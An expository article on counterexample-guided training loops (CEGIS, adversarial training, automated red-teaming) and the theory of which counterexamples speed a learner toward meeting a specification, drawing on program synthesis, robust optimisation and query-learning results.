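# What makes a counterexample most useful when training models to meet a specification

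## The training loop and its parts

Developers sometimes need more from a machine-learning model than good average performance. For example, a collision-avoidance network should never rank the advisories for a pilot in a particular order in certain kinds of encounter, and an assistant that reads its user's email should never send the user's passwords to a stranger. A *specification* is a stated property that the model's output must have on every input in a given set. Ordinary training does not ensure that a model meets a specification, because it scores the model on samples and the model may fail on other inputs.

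A common way to fix a model that violates its specification is to train it in a loop. Each pass starts with a search for a *counterexample*, an input on which the current model violates the specification. The *learner*, the part of the loop that changes the model, then adjusts it to handle that input, and the search runs again. One search and one update make a *round*. Program synthesis, image classification and the safety training of language models all use versions of this loop. There are usually many counterexamples to choose from, and the choice affects how long the loop runs and sometimes whether it ends.

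### Scoring an output

The notation in Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, works for most versions of the training loop. Let N(θ, x) be the output of a model with parameters θ (for a neural network, its weights) on input x. A specification pairs a set X of inputs with a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the model satisfies it when N(θ, x) lies in Y for every x in X.

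A yes-or-no condition doesn't measure how close an output is to violating it, so the loop needs a numeric score to guide the search. A *satisfaction function* f takes an output and returns a number that is zero or more if the output is acceptable and negative otherwise. A counterexample is any x in X with f(N(θ, x)) < 0, and one way to look for one is to minimize f(N(θ, x)) over X.

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius et al., 2021) builds such functions from logical formulas. Each elementary condition becomes an expression that has to be zero or more. "And" becomes a minimum, because every part must hold, and "or" becomes a maximum, because one part is enough. One test case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system of 45 small neural networks. Each network scores five steering advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Under one safety property, when the other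 aircraft is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advisory. The satisfaction function for this property is the largest of the other four scores minus the clear-of-conflict score.

Many functions can encode the same specification, because only the sign of f determines whether the specification is met. Multiplying f by ten leaves the specification unchanged but makes every violation ten times as large, so the size of a violation is meaningful only relative to the chosen f. When a specification combines properties on different scales (another ACAS Xu property caps a raw score at 1500), the "worst" violation may simply be the one measured on the largest scale.

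### One round

The loop is a way of attacking this problem: minimise J(θ), subject to f(N(θ, x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X. Here J stands for whatever else the developer wants to keep small, such as error on the ordinary training data or distance from the original parameters. The difficulty sits in the word "every". X usually holds infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop swaps them for a finite list that grows:

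1. The learner picks the θ that minimises J while keeping f at zero or more on every stored counterexample. At the start there are none.
2. The search looks for an x in X on which the new model violates the specification.
3. If the search returns one, it joins the list and the next round begins. Otherwise the loop stops.

The learner's step does not refer to the rest of X, so the loop works only if getting a short list of inputs right also happens to make the model correct on the others.

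When the model is a neural network, the learner can only approximate its step in the loop. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each stored counterexample that still fails, in proportion to the remaining violation. They retrain, double the penalty weight on any counterexample that still fails, and repeat until all of them pass. The ordinary loss remains in the sum, so training continues to favor good performance on the original task.

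An update does not have to change the model's weights. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answers a question about a scenario, a logic solver checks the answer against formalised requirements, and the feedback goes into the prompt for up to five further attempts. Feedback that included a counterexample outperformed feedback that only named the violated requirements by 18.5 points. The model, prompt and solver were the same in both conditions, so the gap is good evidence that a counterexample adds information beyond which requirements were violated.

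### Verifiers and falsifiers

The training loop can end with a proof only if the search for counterexamples uses a verifier. A *verifier* always finds a counterexample if one exists, so finding none proves that the model meets the specification on all of X. Like a verifier, a *falsifier* returns only real counterexamples, which anyone can confirm by running the model on them, but it can miss some. If it finds none, the model may be perfect or may have failures that are hard to find.

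*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) makes the same distinction between two queries that a learner can send to an oracle, the paper's general term for whatever answers queries. The oracle answers a "counterexample query" with a counterexample if it can find one, whereas it always answers a "correctness query" with one when the candidate is wrong.

A falsifier's results can still be very persuasive. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues attacked image classifiers by repeatedly nudging an image in the direction that raises the model's loss, while keeping it within a small distance of the original. For individual test images, they restarted this attack from 100,000 random points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they grant that isolated points with much higher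 loss could exist.

Falsifiers are useful because they need less computation than verifiers. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, which in practice limits it to fairly small networks. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues therefore run a fast falsifier in every round and call a verifier only when the falsifier finds nothing more. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop resumes. Practical verifiers also have time limits and may return "unknown", as theirs did in 2 of 36 aircraft cases. When that happens, the verifier has no advantage over a falsifier because it hasn't proved anything.

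### Three versions of the loop

CEGIS, short for counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, comes from research on programs that write programs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) combines two logic solvers. One fills the gaps in an unfinished program so that it works on the inputs collected so far, and the other checks the result against all inputs.

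*Adversarial training* means training on inputs that an attack has altered to make the current model fail. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's attacker model of the same name, cites 2014 work by Goodfellow and colleagues on small image classifiers as an early example. In *automated red-teaming*, one model (the attacker) looks for inputs that make another (the defender) misbehave. *GPT-Red* cites Perez and colleagues (2022) for this method and gives the expense of human testers as the motive.

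| | What the loop trains | What searches | What the learner receives | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGIS | A program with gaps to fill | A verifier, usually a logic solver | An input on which the candidate program fails, kept for all later rounds | When the verifier finds no failure, or when no candidate program is left |
| Adversarial training | A neural network, classically an image classifier | An attack that follows the model's gradients, run around each training example | The altered example with its correct label | After a set amount of training |
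| Automated red-teaming | A language model, and often the attacker too | The attacker model | The attack in its context, with a reward for resisting it | After a set amount of training |

When CEGIS stops, it has shown, for the inputs it covers, either that the program is correct or that no way of filling the gaps works. Solar-Lezama (2012) notes in *Program sketching* that this guarantee extends only to inputs up to a chosen bound, and that users can replace the verifier with an incomplete method such as automated test generation, in which case CEGIS no longer proves its result.

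Adversarial training has no comparable stopping point. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as minimising, over the network's parameters θ, the average across the data of the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause. Because the objective is an average rather than a constraint on each image, the network can trade failures on some images for successes on others, and training can end with many known failures. Their network for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. When training ended, the attack could still produce a counterexample for each of the other 54%.

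### A model with one parameter

Boetius and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. The model has a single parameter θ and outputs θ − x. The specification requires the output to be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1, so f(y) = y and X = [0, 1]. The learner should choose the value of θ closest to zero that satisfies the specification, so J(θ) = |θ|.

The hardest input is x = 1, so the answer is θ = 1. The loop starts with no stored counterexamples, so the learner sets θ = 0, and the model fails on every x above 0. Infinitely many counterexamples are then available, and whether the loop ever reaches θ = 1 depends on which ones the search returns.

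### Severity, margin, slack and diversity

The *severity* of a violation is how far the output f falls below zero. If θ is 0.4, the input x = 1 gives an output of −0.6, a severity of 0.6, while x = 0.5 gives a severity of 0.1.

*Margin* is the smallest change to the input x that flips the model between satisfying and violating the specification. At θ = 0.4 the model satisfies the specification up to x = 0.4, so x = 1 has a margin of 0.6. This equals its severity only because the output falls by one unit for each unit of x. If the output were instead 1 for x up to 0.5 and −5 beyond, x = 0.51 and x = 0.9 would both have a severity of 5, but their margins would be 0.01 and 0.4.

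Image classifiers routinely produce severe violations with small margins. Suppose a specification requires that changing each pixel by up to 0.03 never alters the label of a correctly classified picture. Every counterexample then lies within 0.03 of a picture the model gets right, so its margin is at most 0.03. Its severity, the wrong label's score minus the right label's, can still be large. If f changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, severity cannot exceed L times the margin, so a severe failure with a tiny margin is a sign of a steep model.

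*Slack* is how far above zero the updated model must score on a stored counterexample. With x = 0.5 stored and no slack, the learner in the one-parameter example sets θ = 0.5, and the output on that input is exactly zero. With a slack of 0.1, it sets θ = 0.6, which also fixes every untested x between 0.5 and 0.6. Boetius and colleagues mostly use a slack of 0.0001, but for one algorithm they use 0.01 to keep rounding errors from undoing the repair.

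*Diversity* is how well a set of counterexamples covers different kinds of failure. The one-parameter model can fail in only one way, so the largest stored x makes all the smaller ones redundant. Diversity matters when a model can fail in more than one way. Boetius and colleagues also repair models that predict where a number sits in a sorted list, with an allowed error of 100 places in either direction. Training such a model on fifty examples of overshooting lowers its predictions but does nothing to prevent undershooting, which the correction may well cause.

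### Four meanings of "useful"

A counterexample can be useful because it saves rounds, but how many it saves depends on the learner. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) tests counterexamples on models other than the one that generated them. In 118 hard cases of failed program repair, it keeps the faulty program and error message fixed and changes only the source of the counterexample. Switching from the baseline source to the best learned one raised the successes of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 37 to 46 and those of DeepSeek-V4 from 14 to 23. Qwen3-Coder went from 16 to 18, a difference that could easily be noise.

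Reducing the number of rounds does not always save computation. Jha and Seshia separate the number of rounds from the computation needed for each search and each update, and the total depends on all three. Spending an hour to find one counterexample wastes time if it replaces five that take a minute each. On the larger networks tested by Boetius and colleagues, searching for the worst violation often saved rounds but usually lost more time than it saved.

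A model can also fail on inputs that the loop never saw. A proof rules out failures inside X, but X can be small. In one experiment, Boetius and colleagues repair a classifier of handwritten digits until a verifier confirms that it is robust around 25 chosen images, but the proof does not cover the regions around the tens of thousands of others. Without a proof, the risk is greater. Wallace and colleagues warn that language models trained on a limited stock of attacks quickly overfit to its patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

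Finally, a repair can damage ordinary performance, and how much depends largely on the learner. On the aircraft networks, the tool from Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired 28 of 36 cases, and a rival tool, nRepair, repaired 29. But the median network from their tool still agreed with the original network's advice on 99.5% of test inputs, compared with 87.6% for nRepair.

The choice of counterexamples can also matter, but usually doesn't. When Boetius and colleagues kept the learner fixed and changed how they searched for counterexamples, median agreement with the original aircraft networks stayed between 99.5% and 99.6%. But one network agreed with its original on 99.5% of inputs when repaired with counterexamples from a verifier alone, and on only 14.5% when a falsifier supplied counterexamples first. Both repaired versions passed the verifier. Their scores had changed by nearly the same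 amount on average, 0.17 and 0.16, so presumably many advisories had been close to tied and a small shift reversed their order.

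## How a counterexample rules out wrong candidates

The simplest kind of learner chooses from a fixed list of candidates. When the search returns a counterexample, the learner removes every candidate that fails on it, including the one it just proposed, and picks its next guess from the rest. CEGIS works this way. A counterexample is more useful the more wrong candidates it removes, so one can be as useful as hundreds of others. A neural network's continuous parameters don't form such a list, but the idea is easiest to see with one.

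### One run of CEGIS

Solar-Lezama calls an unfinished program a sketch and marks each gap in it with two question marks. The smallest example computes y = x × ?? and requires y to equal x + x. Suppose that the gap can hold any whole number from 0 to 31. A run might go like this:

1. The loop starts from a random input, say x = 0. Zero times anything is zero, so all 32 candidates pass and none drops out.
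2. The learner picks any remaining candidate, say 7.
3. The verifier looks for an input on which 7x differs from x + x, and returns x = 3.
4. The learner keeps only the constants h for which 3h = 6. This removes 31 candidates and leaves 2.
5. The verifier finds no input on which 2x differs from x + x, so the loop stops.

If the specification had asked for x + x + 1, the input x = 0 would have removed all 32 candidates at once, and the loop would have reported that no constant works.

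Some sketches have more than 2³⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to list, so the learner stores a logical formula that describes the remaining candidates. It adds a condition to the formula for each counterexample, then uses a solver to find any solution.

In *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Alur, Bodik and colleagues trace a longer run, in which the program must return the larger of two integers. The learner tries expressions in order of size and sends one to the verifier only if it is correct on every stored counterexample.

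| Candidate sent to the verifier | Counterexample (x, y) | Candidate's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x | none | – | – |

The learner generated about 200 expressions, but the verifier had to examine only five. Running an expression on four stored inputs takes almost no computation, whereas a call to the verifier can take a lot.

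### How many candidates one counterexample removes

A counterexample always removes the candidate it refutes, but it need not remove any other. In the worst case, the loop goes through every candidate one at a time. Solar-Lezama's method relies on an empirical guess, the "bounded observation hypothesis", that this rarely happens. For most sketches, a few inputs should cover the ordinary case and all the corner cases, so that any candidate that handles them handles every input. For a routine that deletes an item from a linked list, those inputs would be deletions from the middle, the head, the tail, and a list with one item.

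Measurements on 30 sketches mostly support the guess. The number of rounds rose with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates, and this relationship explained about two thirds of the variation. On the fitted line, each extra round corresponds to about 40,000 times as many candidates. In one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the loop found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying about 600 candidates.

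The choice of counterexample seems to have made little difference to the number of rounds in these runs. The solver's choices varied from run to run, but the number of rounds had a standard deviation of two or less on 25 of the 30 sketches. Solar-Lezama infers that something intrinsic to each problem sets the number of rounds. That inference is reasonable for the counterexamples a solver happens to return, but the experiment didn't test ones chosen to be especially good or bad.

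For some problems, choosing better counterexamples doesn't reduce the number of rounds. One of the 30 sketches adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table, and the learner has to fill in the table. Each input determines only one entry, so the loop needed as many rounds as there are inputs.

Recording a counterexample carelessly can cause the same problem. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, describes a learner that has to arrange three operations (add 10, double, add 1) to compute (x + 10) × 2 + 1. Suppose it doubles first, then adds 10, then adds 1. For x = 1, the intermediate values are 2 and 12, and the result is 13 instead of 23. One natural encoding stores those intermediate values as part of the counterexample and checks the output only of programs that produce them. The learner can then swap the last two operations. The new program still returns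 13, but its intermediate values are 2 and 3, so the stored counterexample no longer applies to it. Storing only the input and recomputing the intermediate values for each candidate fixes this, because the counterexample then rules out both programs.

### One positive point among 1,000

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that submits a candidate and receives either "yes" or a counterexample with the correct answer for that input. Angluin called this exchange an equivalence query and assumed nothing about which counterexample the learner receives.

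Suppose exactly one of 1,000 points is positive, so there are 1,000 candidates, one for each point. If the learner guesses point 17 and the truth is point 600, the guess is wrong on exactly those two points. Receiving point 17 as a counterexample, labeled "negative", rules out only the learner's guess, while receiving point 600, labeled "positive", rules out all 999 wrong candidates.

An opponent who always returns the guessed point can therefore force 999 queries. If a coin flip decides between the two failures instead, each wrong guess has a 50% chance of revealing the target, and the learner needs about two counterexamples on average, regardless of the number of points.

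The learner can also protect itself by guessing something that is not on the list. If it guesses "every point is negative", the only possible counterexample is the positive point. Angluin describes the general version, now known as the *halving algorithm*, in which the learner's guess labels each input by a majority vote of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample contradicts the majority, so it removes at least half of the list. With 1,000 candidates, nine counterexamples are always enough to identify the correct one.

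Halving has two drawbacks. Angluin points out that keeping track of every remaining candidate is infeasible in most domains. The majority's answer may also not be a valid candidate. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) gives the example of learning a ranking. If the remaining candidates are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. Braverman, Livni and colleagues also note in that paper that updates to a deployed model usually change its parameters within a fixed architecture, so the learner has to choose from the list of candidates.

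### A threshold on a line

Now suppose that the points 1 to 1,000 lie on a line, and that every point from some threshold T upwards is positive. There are again 1,000 candidates. A guess g below T wrongly marks all the points from g to T − 1 as positive. A counterexample at one of these points, x, rules out every threshold up to and including x.

If the true threshold T is 1,000 and a learner always guesses the lowest remaining threshold, the counterexample next to the guess removes only that guess, so the learner needs 999 such counterexamples. The counterexample next to the true threshold, at T − 1, removes everything below T, and the next guess is correct. A random counterexample lands on average about halfway between the guess and the true threshold. With random counterexamples, the learner needs an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/999, or about 7.5.

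A learner that guesses the middle of the remaining thresholds does much better against unhelpful counterexamples, because any failure shows which side of the guess the true threshold is on.

| Counterexample returned | Needed by the lowest-first learner | Needed by the middle-first learner |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the guess | 999 | At most 9 |
| Random | About 7.5 on average | At most 9 |
| Next to the true threshold | 1 | At most 2 |

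The value of a counterexample depends heavily on what the learner guesses. The best choice of counterexample beats the worst by a factor of 999 for the lowest-first learner, but the worst choice adds only a few rounds for the middle-first learner.

### The Littlestone dimension

The list of single points and the list of thresholds both have 1,000 entries, but the thresholds are much harder to learn. The *Littlestone dimension* measures this difficulty. It is defined using a tree of questions about the correct labels of inputs, where each question has two possible answers and each answer leads to another question. The dimension is the greatest depth the tree can have while every sequence of answers still fits some candidate on the list.

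For single points, the dimension is 1 because a "positive" answer to any question leaves only one candidate, so no later question has two possible answers. For thresholds, it is 9. Binary search keeps both answers possible for nine questions, which requires 2⁹ = 512 candidates, and a tenth question would require 1,024.

The dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, and often far smaller. It gives the number of counterexamples an opponent can force on the best possible learner, if the learner may guess outside the list. For single points, the general halving bound of nine is therefore far too high.

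### Teachers and verifiers

A helpful teacher who knows the target can choose examples that rule out wrong candidates faster than an opponent's would. The *teaching dimension* of a list of candidates is the number of labelled examples this teacher needs to rule out every candidate but the target, for the target that needs the most. It is 1 for single points, since the positive point is enough. It is 2 for thresholds, since the teacher needs the last negative point and the first positive one.

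Jha and Seshia present the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of counterexamples that a loop needs, which is right if the examples alone have to identify the target. A loop with a verifier can finish sooner, because the verifier can accept a correct guess while other candidates still fit the examples. For example, if the candidate "every point is negative" is added to the 1,000 single points, a teacher using examples alone must show all 1,000 points to teach it. But a learner that guesses it first either gets a "yes" or receives the positive point, so it never needs more than one counterexample.

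Jha and Seshia prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of counterexamples is NP-hard, even for a teacher who knows the target. Each counterexample rules out some of the wrong candidates, and ruling out all of them with as few counterexamples as possible is the set cover problem.

A verifier has less information than a teacher because it has only the specification, which may allow more than one correct program. Another of Solar-Lezama's sketches requires an output between 2x + y and 2x + y + 2. The programs 2x + y and 2x + y + 1 are both correct, so the verifier can't attach a single right answer to a counterexample. It can show only that an output is unacceptable. An ordinary verifier also returns whichever counterexample its solver's heuristics reach first, without looking for the one that would remove the most candidates.

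### Smallest counterexamples

A verifier could still follow a simple rule, such as returning the smallest counterexample. People who debug programs by hand like small failing inputs because they make the error easier to find. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) asked whether returning the smallest counterexample would let CEGIS learn programs that it otherwise could not.

Their example is a program that should accept the whole-number points in the square with corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The candidates are all rectangles, so there are infinitely many. Suppose the learner starts by accepting every point and always receives the failure nearest the centre. It might get (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which fix all four sides. If the verifier may return any failure, the first could be a million units away and exclude only enormous rectangles. It isn't obvious that the learner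 would ever reach the square.

Jha and Seshia prove that the loop can learn everything from arbitrary counterexamples that it can learn from the smallest ones, because the learner can find the smallest counterexample itself. Suppose the verifier refutes a candidate with input number 50. The learner then goes through the inputs that the refuted candidate accepts, from the lowest number up, and for each one submits an artificial candidate that accepts only that input. The first input whose candidate the verifier rejects is the smallest counterexample.

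That detour can take up to 50 extra queries in a single round, which the theorem does not count. The theorem is about *learning in the limit*, where the learner must settle on a correct program after some finite number of rounds, with no bound on that number. A loop that needs three rounds and one that needs a billion count as equally successful. The result therefore doesn't show whether smallest counterexamples make learning faster, and Jha and Seshia explicitly leave the question of speed to later work.

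Their longer paper also limits the size of the counterexamples and the learner's memory. A learner with fixed memory keeps its current candidate and a limited amount of other information, instead of every example it has seen. In all cases, the learner also receives a stream of inputs that a correct program accepts.

| Counterexamples returned | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with fixed memory |
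|---|---|---|
| The smallest | Learns the same as with arbitrary ones | Learns the same |
| Only those below a fixed size | Learns less | Learns less |
| Only those smaller than the largest accepted example so far | Learns less | Learns some things that it otherwise could not, and misses others |

Limiting the size of the inputs a verifier searches can hide errors that appear only on large ones. Suppose the correct program accepts either every whole number or every number up to some unknown limit. Accepted examples alone can't show which, because a larger number might also be accepted. A single counterexample to "every number" would show that there is a limit. But if the limit is 5,000, a verifier that searches only below 100 never finds a counterexample. Neither does one that searches only below the largest accepted example, since every counterexample is larger than that. Engineers often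 search this way, by simulating a system only for as long as its known good runs last.

The gain in the bottom right corner of the table comes mainly from the learner recovering information about past examples, rather than from better counterexamples. The verifier's size limit depends on past examples, some of which the learner had no room to store. In Jha and Seshia's construction, the learner submits candidates it already knows are wrong and uses whether the verifier returns a counterexample to work out how large the accepted examples have been. A learner with unlimited memory already has that information.

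### Random and symmetric counterexamples

With a finite list of candidates, the loop always ends, so only its speed matters. Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, considered a learner that must guess from the list and a teacher who draws each counterexample at random from a known distribution. If an opponent chooses the counterexamples instead, it can force a number of queries proportional to n, the number of candidates. With random counterexamples, their algorithm needs at most log₂ n queries on average. This is roughly as few as the halving algorithm needs, although that algorithm can also guess outside the list.

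*Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) replaces the logarithm with twice the Littlestone dimension. This lowers the bound from about 10 to 2 for the 1,000 single points but raises it to 18 for the 1,000 thresholds, so the newer bound helps mainly when a list is long but simple.

Braverman and colleagues show that the randomness isn't essential. They call a source of counterexamples *symmetric* if swapping the guess and the target would not change which counterexample it returns, or the probabilities if the choice is random. A source that picks counterexamples at random is symmetric. So is one that returns the first input, in some fixed order, on which the guess and the target disagree, which includes returning the simplest failure. The opponent who always returns the guessed point is not symmetric, because swapping the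 guess and the target would change that point.

Against any symmetric source, some learner can find the target in an average number of queries proportional to the Littlestone dimension d. A counterexample x is an input that the guess and the target label differently. If the candidates that agree with the guess on x and those that agree with the target on x both still had dimension d, then asking about x first would make a tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible for a list of dimension d. So at least one of the two labels lowers the dimension. A symmetric source cannot systematically favor the label that keeps the dimension high, because it would return the same x if the guess and the target were swapped. By choosing its guesses at random with suitable probabilities, the learner can ensure that the dimension falls at least half the time. After the dimension has fallen d times, only one candidate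 is left.

The bound can't be improved in general, since for every list some symmetric source forces a number of queries proportional to d. But the bound assumes that the learner knows how the source behaves and guesses accordingly. Smallest counterexamples can be the best or the worst choice, depending on the learner. In the threshold example, suppose the source always returns the smallest failing input. A learner that guesses the lowest remaining threshold may need 999 counterexamples, because the smallest failure is the one next to its guess. A learner that guesses the highest needs only one, because the smallest failure is the true threshold.

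### When the correct answer is missing

So far each counterexample has come with the correct label. Braverman and colleagues point out that users who flag a chatbot's reply as wrong often don't supply a better one. With two labels, the missing label makes no difference, because ruling out one leaves the other. With k labels, the learner finds out only that one of them is wrong, and the average number of queries rises, to at most on the order of d × k × log k.

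Some lists of candidates are this hard to narrow down. In one, each input and each candidate is a sequence of d numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and the output is a single number in the same range. There are about pᵈ candidates, so the logarithm of their number starts near d × log p. Learning that one output is wrong on a random failing input lowers this logarithm by only about 1/p on average, so the learner needs around d × p × log p counterexamples. Other lists may need fewer, and nobody has found a formula that gives the exact number for every list.

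When an input has many possible answers, recording the correct answer to a failure is far more useful than recording only that the model's answer was wrong. A counterexample's value therefore depends on the label as well as the input, because the same input can rule out nearly all the wrong candidates with its correct label but hardly any without it.

### Infinite lists

The bounds for random and symmetric counterexamples hold only for finite lists. Suppose exactly one whole number, of any size, is labeled positive, and the source draws number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ before discarding inputs that are not counterexamples. The Littlestone dimension is still 1. But if the learner guesses 5 and the target is 50, the source almost always returns 5, because 5 is far more likely to be drawn than 50. For any sequence of guesses and any number of rounds, there is a target so improbable that the learner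 will almost certainly receive only its own guesses back.

On a finite list, the learner can avoid this by guessing the least probable remaining point. The target is then at least as probable as the guess, so the learner receives the target as the counterexample at least half the time. This strategy doesn't work on an infinite list, which has no least probable point.

CEGIS can also run forever on an infinite list of candidates, even with a perfect verifier. One of Solar-Lezama's sketches requires a constant whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 without end. No whole number has this property, but for any finite set of digit positions, some whole number matches the pattern. The learner can therefore always propose another candidate, in which the verifier will find another wrong digit. If the constant has a maximum size, the loop eventually runs out of candidates and reports that no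 solution exists.

Chase and colleagues offer one way around the problem when the target comes from a known probability distribution. The learner starts with a finite set of candidates that probably contains the target, and widens the set if that fails. For a countable list of candidates, the average number of queries is then nearly proportional to the Littlestone dimension. This average is over targets as well as counterexamples, so an improbable target can still take arbitrarily long to find.

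## Severity: the worst violation or the first one found

If the list of candidates is finite, the loop always ends, even when the search returns unhelpful counterexamples. But a neural network's weights vary continuously, so each counterexample can rule out so little that the loop runs forever. Searching for the most severe violation, instead of accepting the first one found, is one safeguard. However, it takes more computation in each round, and a small change to the learner can give the same protection.

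### Two searches on the one-parameter model

The one-parameter model must keep θ − x at zero or more for every x from 0 to 1, and the learner starts at θ = 0. A search for the worst violation returns x = 1, and the learner sets θ = 1. The next search finds no violation, so the loop needs one repair.

Boetius and colleagues then consider a search that returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N.

| Round | Input returned | Its severity | Worst severity available | θ after the repair |
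|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.0076 | 0.591 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.0001 | 0.510 | 0.490 |

Each input is larger than the current θ, so it is a counterexample. The learner picks the smallest θ that fixes x, which is x itself, so each repair raises θ by the severity of the violation. The severity in round N is 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)), and these amounts add up to only 1/2 over infinitely many rounds. θ therefore approaches 1/2 but never passes it, and every x from 1/2 to 1 still fails.

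This happens only when the search returns unusually unhelpful counterexamples. If the search picked a failing input at random, the distance between θ and 1 would halve on average in each round, and θ would come within 0.001 of 1 after about eight rounds. θ would still never reach 1, so a verifier could always find another counterexample. The learner also contributes to the problem, because it always picks a θ that only just passes the stored inputs.

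### How much one violation rules out

If moving the parameters by one unit changes the score f(N(θ, x)) by at most L on any input, and the current model scores −v on some input, then the parameters must move at least v/L for the score on that input to reach zero. Storing a violation of severity v therefore excludes every parameter setting closer than v/L to the current one. In the one-parameter model, L is 1, and the loop stalls because the excluded distances shrink too fast.

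Unlike severity, the excluded distance doesn't depend on how f is scaled, because rescaling f changes v and L by the same factor.

Now suppose that the model has n parameters, that they stay inside a ball of radius R, and that the search returns only violations of at least ε. The number of rounds then has a limit:

1. Each new model passes all the stored counterexamples, so it is at least ε/L away from every earlier model.
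2. Balls of radius ε/(2L) around the models therefore do not overlap.
3. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius R + ε/(2L).
4. Volume grows with the nth power of the radius, so there can be at most (1 + 2RL/ε)ⁿ of them.

For the one-parameter model with θ between 0 and 1, R is 1/2, and a threshold of ε = 0.1 allows at most 11 rounds. A larger model, such as one ACAS Xu network, has 13,305 weights and biases, so even if 2RL/ε were only 1, the limit would be 2 to the power 13,305, a number with about 4,000 digits. The argument proves that the loop ends, but for models of this size it gives no useful estimate of how many rounds that takes.

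These steps need only a verifier that returns a violation of at least ε or proves that none exists. The violation doesn't have to be the worst one. Even after such a proof, the model may still have violations smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1, the one-parameter loop could stop at θ = 0.95, with every x above 0.95 still failing.

### Approximate searches for the worst case

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, use this argument to show that a loop of the same kind ends. Their subject is robust optimization, in which a design has to meet its constraints for every possible value of some uncertain quantities. The loop alternates between choosing the best design for the scenarios collected so far and searching for the scenario that breaks it worst. (Their printed limit on the number of rounds lacks the factor of 2, because one step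 uses a ball's diameter as its radius.)

Their proof carries over to neural networks because it doesn't require the problem to be convex. Convexity only makes the learner's step tractable. The proof assumes an exact search for the worst case, but exactness matters mainly for deciding when to stop the loop. An approximate search underestimates the worst violation, so the loop may stop too early.

Mutapcic and Boyd advise varying the search effort. For example, a search that runs a local optimizer from random starting points can use a few starting points in most rounds and as many as possible for the check that ends the loop. In a test with 50 variables and 100 constraints, they compared an exact search with one deliberately limited to 10% accuracy. The exact search converged in fewer rounds, though it added more constraints per round.

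For one of their problems, they had no exact search. The task was to push two masses, connected by springs and dampers, into a target position without knowing the masses, stiffness and damping precisely. They checked only the 64 corners of the range of possible values. After six rounds, the worst error they could find had fallen from 0.68 to 0.15, and neither local searches from the corners nor random samples found a larger one. This is decent evidence for the design, but it doesn't prove that no larger error exists.

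Severity can also determine which counterexamples to keep. In the 50-variable test, Mutapcic and Boyd stored only the 250 most violated constraints. The loop progressed more slowly and erratically but still converged to the best solution.

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, state how much search error the stopping rule allows. Suppose the final violation must not exceed 0.1. A search that always comes within 0.05 of the worst violation is accurate enough, provided the loop stops only when the search returns a violation of 0.05 or less.

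They also replace the learner with one that takes a small step to reduce the latest violation, rather than solving the whole problem again with a longer list. The final answer is the average of all the models along the way. The number of rounds then grows like 1/ε² and hardly depends on the number of parameters. In their experiments, the small steps were faster than re-solving on large problems but slower on small ones. The guarantee requires convexity, because averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one.

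The exponential limit seems far too pessimistic for most robust optimization problems. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that such loops often get close to the best solution in very few rounds, which is one reason they are popular.

### Slack instead of severity

The learner can guarantee progress, however mild the violations the search finds, if it raises the score of every stored counterexample to at least δ, the slack, instead of just to zero. Each counterexample scores below zero on the model it was found for and at least δ on every later model, so each new model is more than δ/L away from every earlier one. By the same volume argument, the loop runs for at most (1 + 2RL/δ)ⁿ rounds.

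In the one-parameter model with δ = 0.1, the learner sets θ to at least x + 0.1. Since x was larger than the old θ, each repair raises θ by more than 0.1. After ten repairs θ is above 1 and no counterexample is left, even if the search always returned an input barely above θ.

A threshold on severity can also let the loop end with small violations still in place. Slack avoids this because the verifier still looks for violations of any size, so when it finds none, the model satisfies the specification exactly.

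However, the learner has to do more than the specification requires. If the search returns x = 1, the learner sets θ = 1.1, although θ = 1 would be enough. A larger δ gives a better guarantee on the number of rounds but can move the model further from the best acceptable one.

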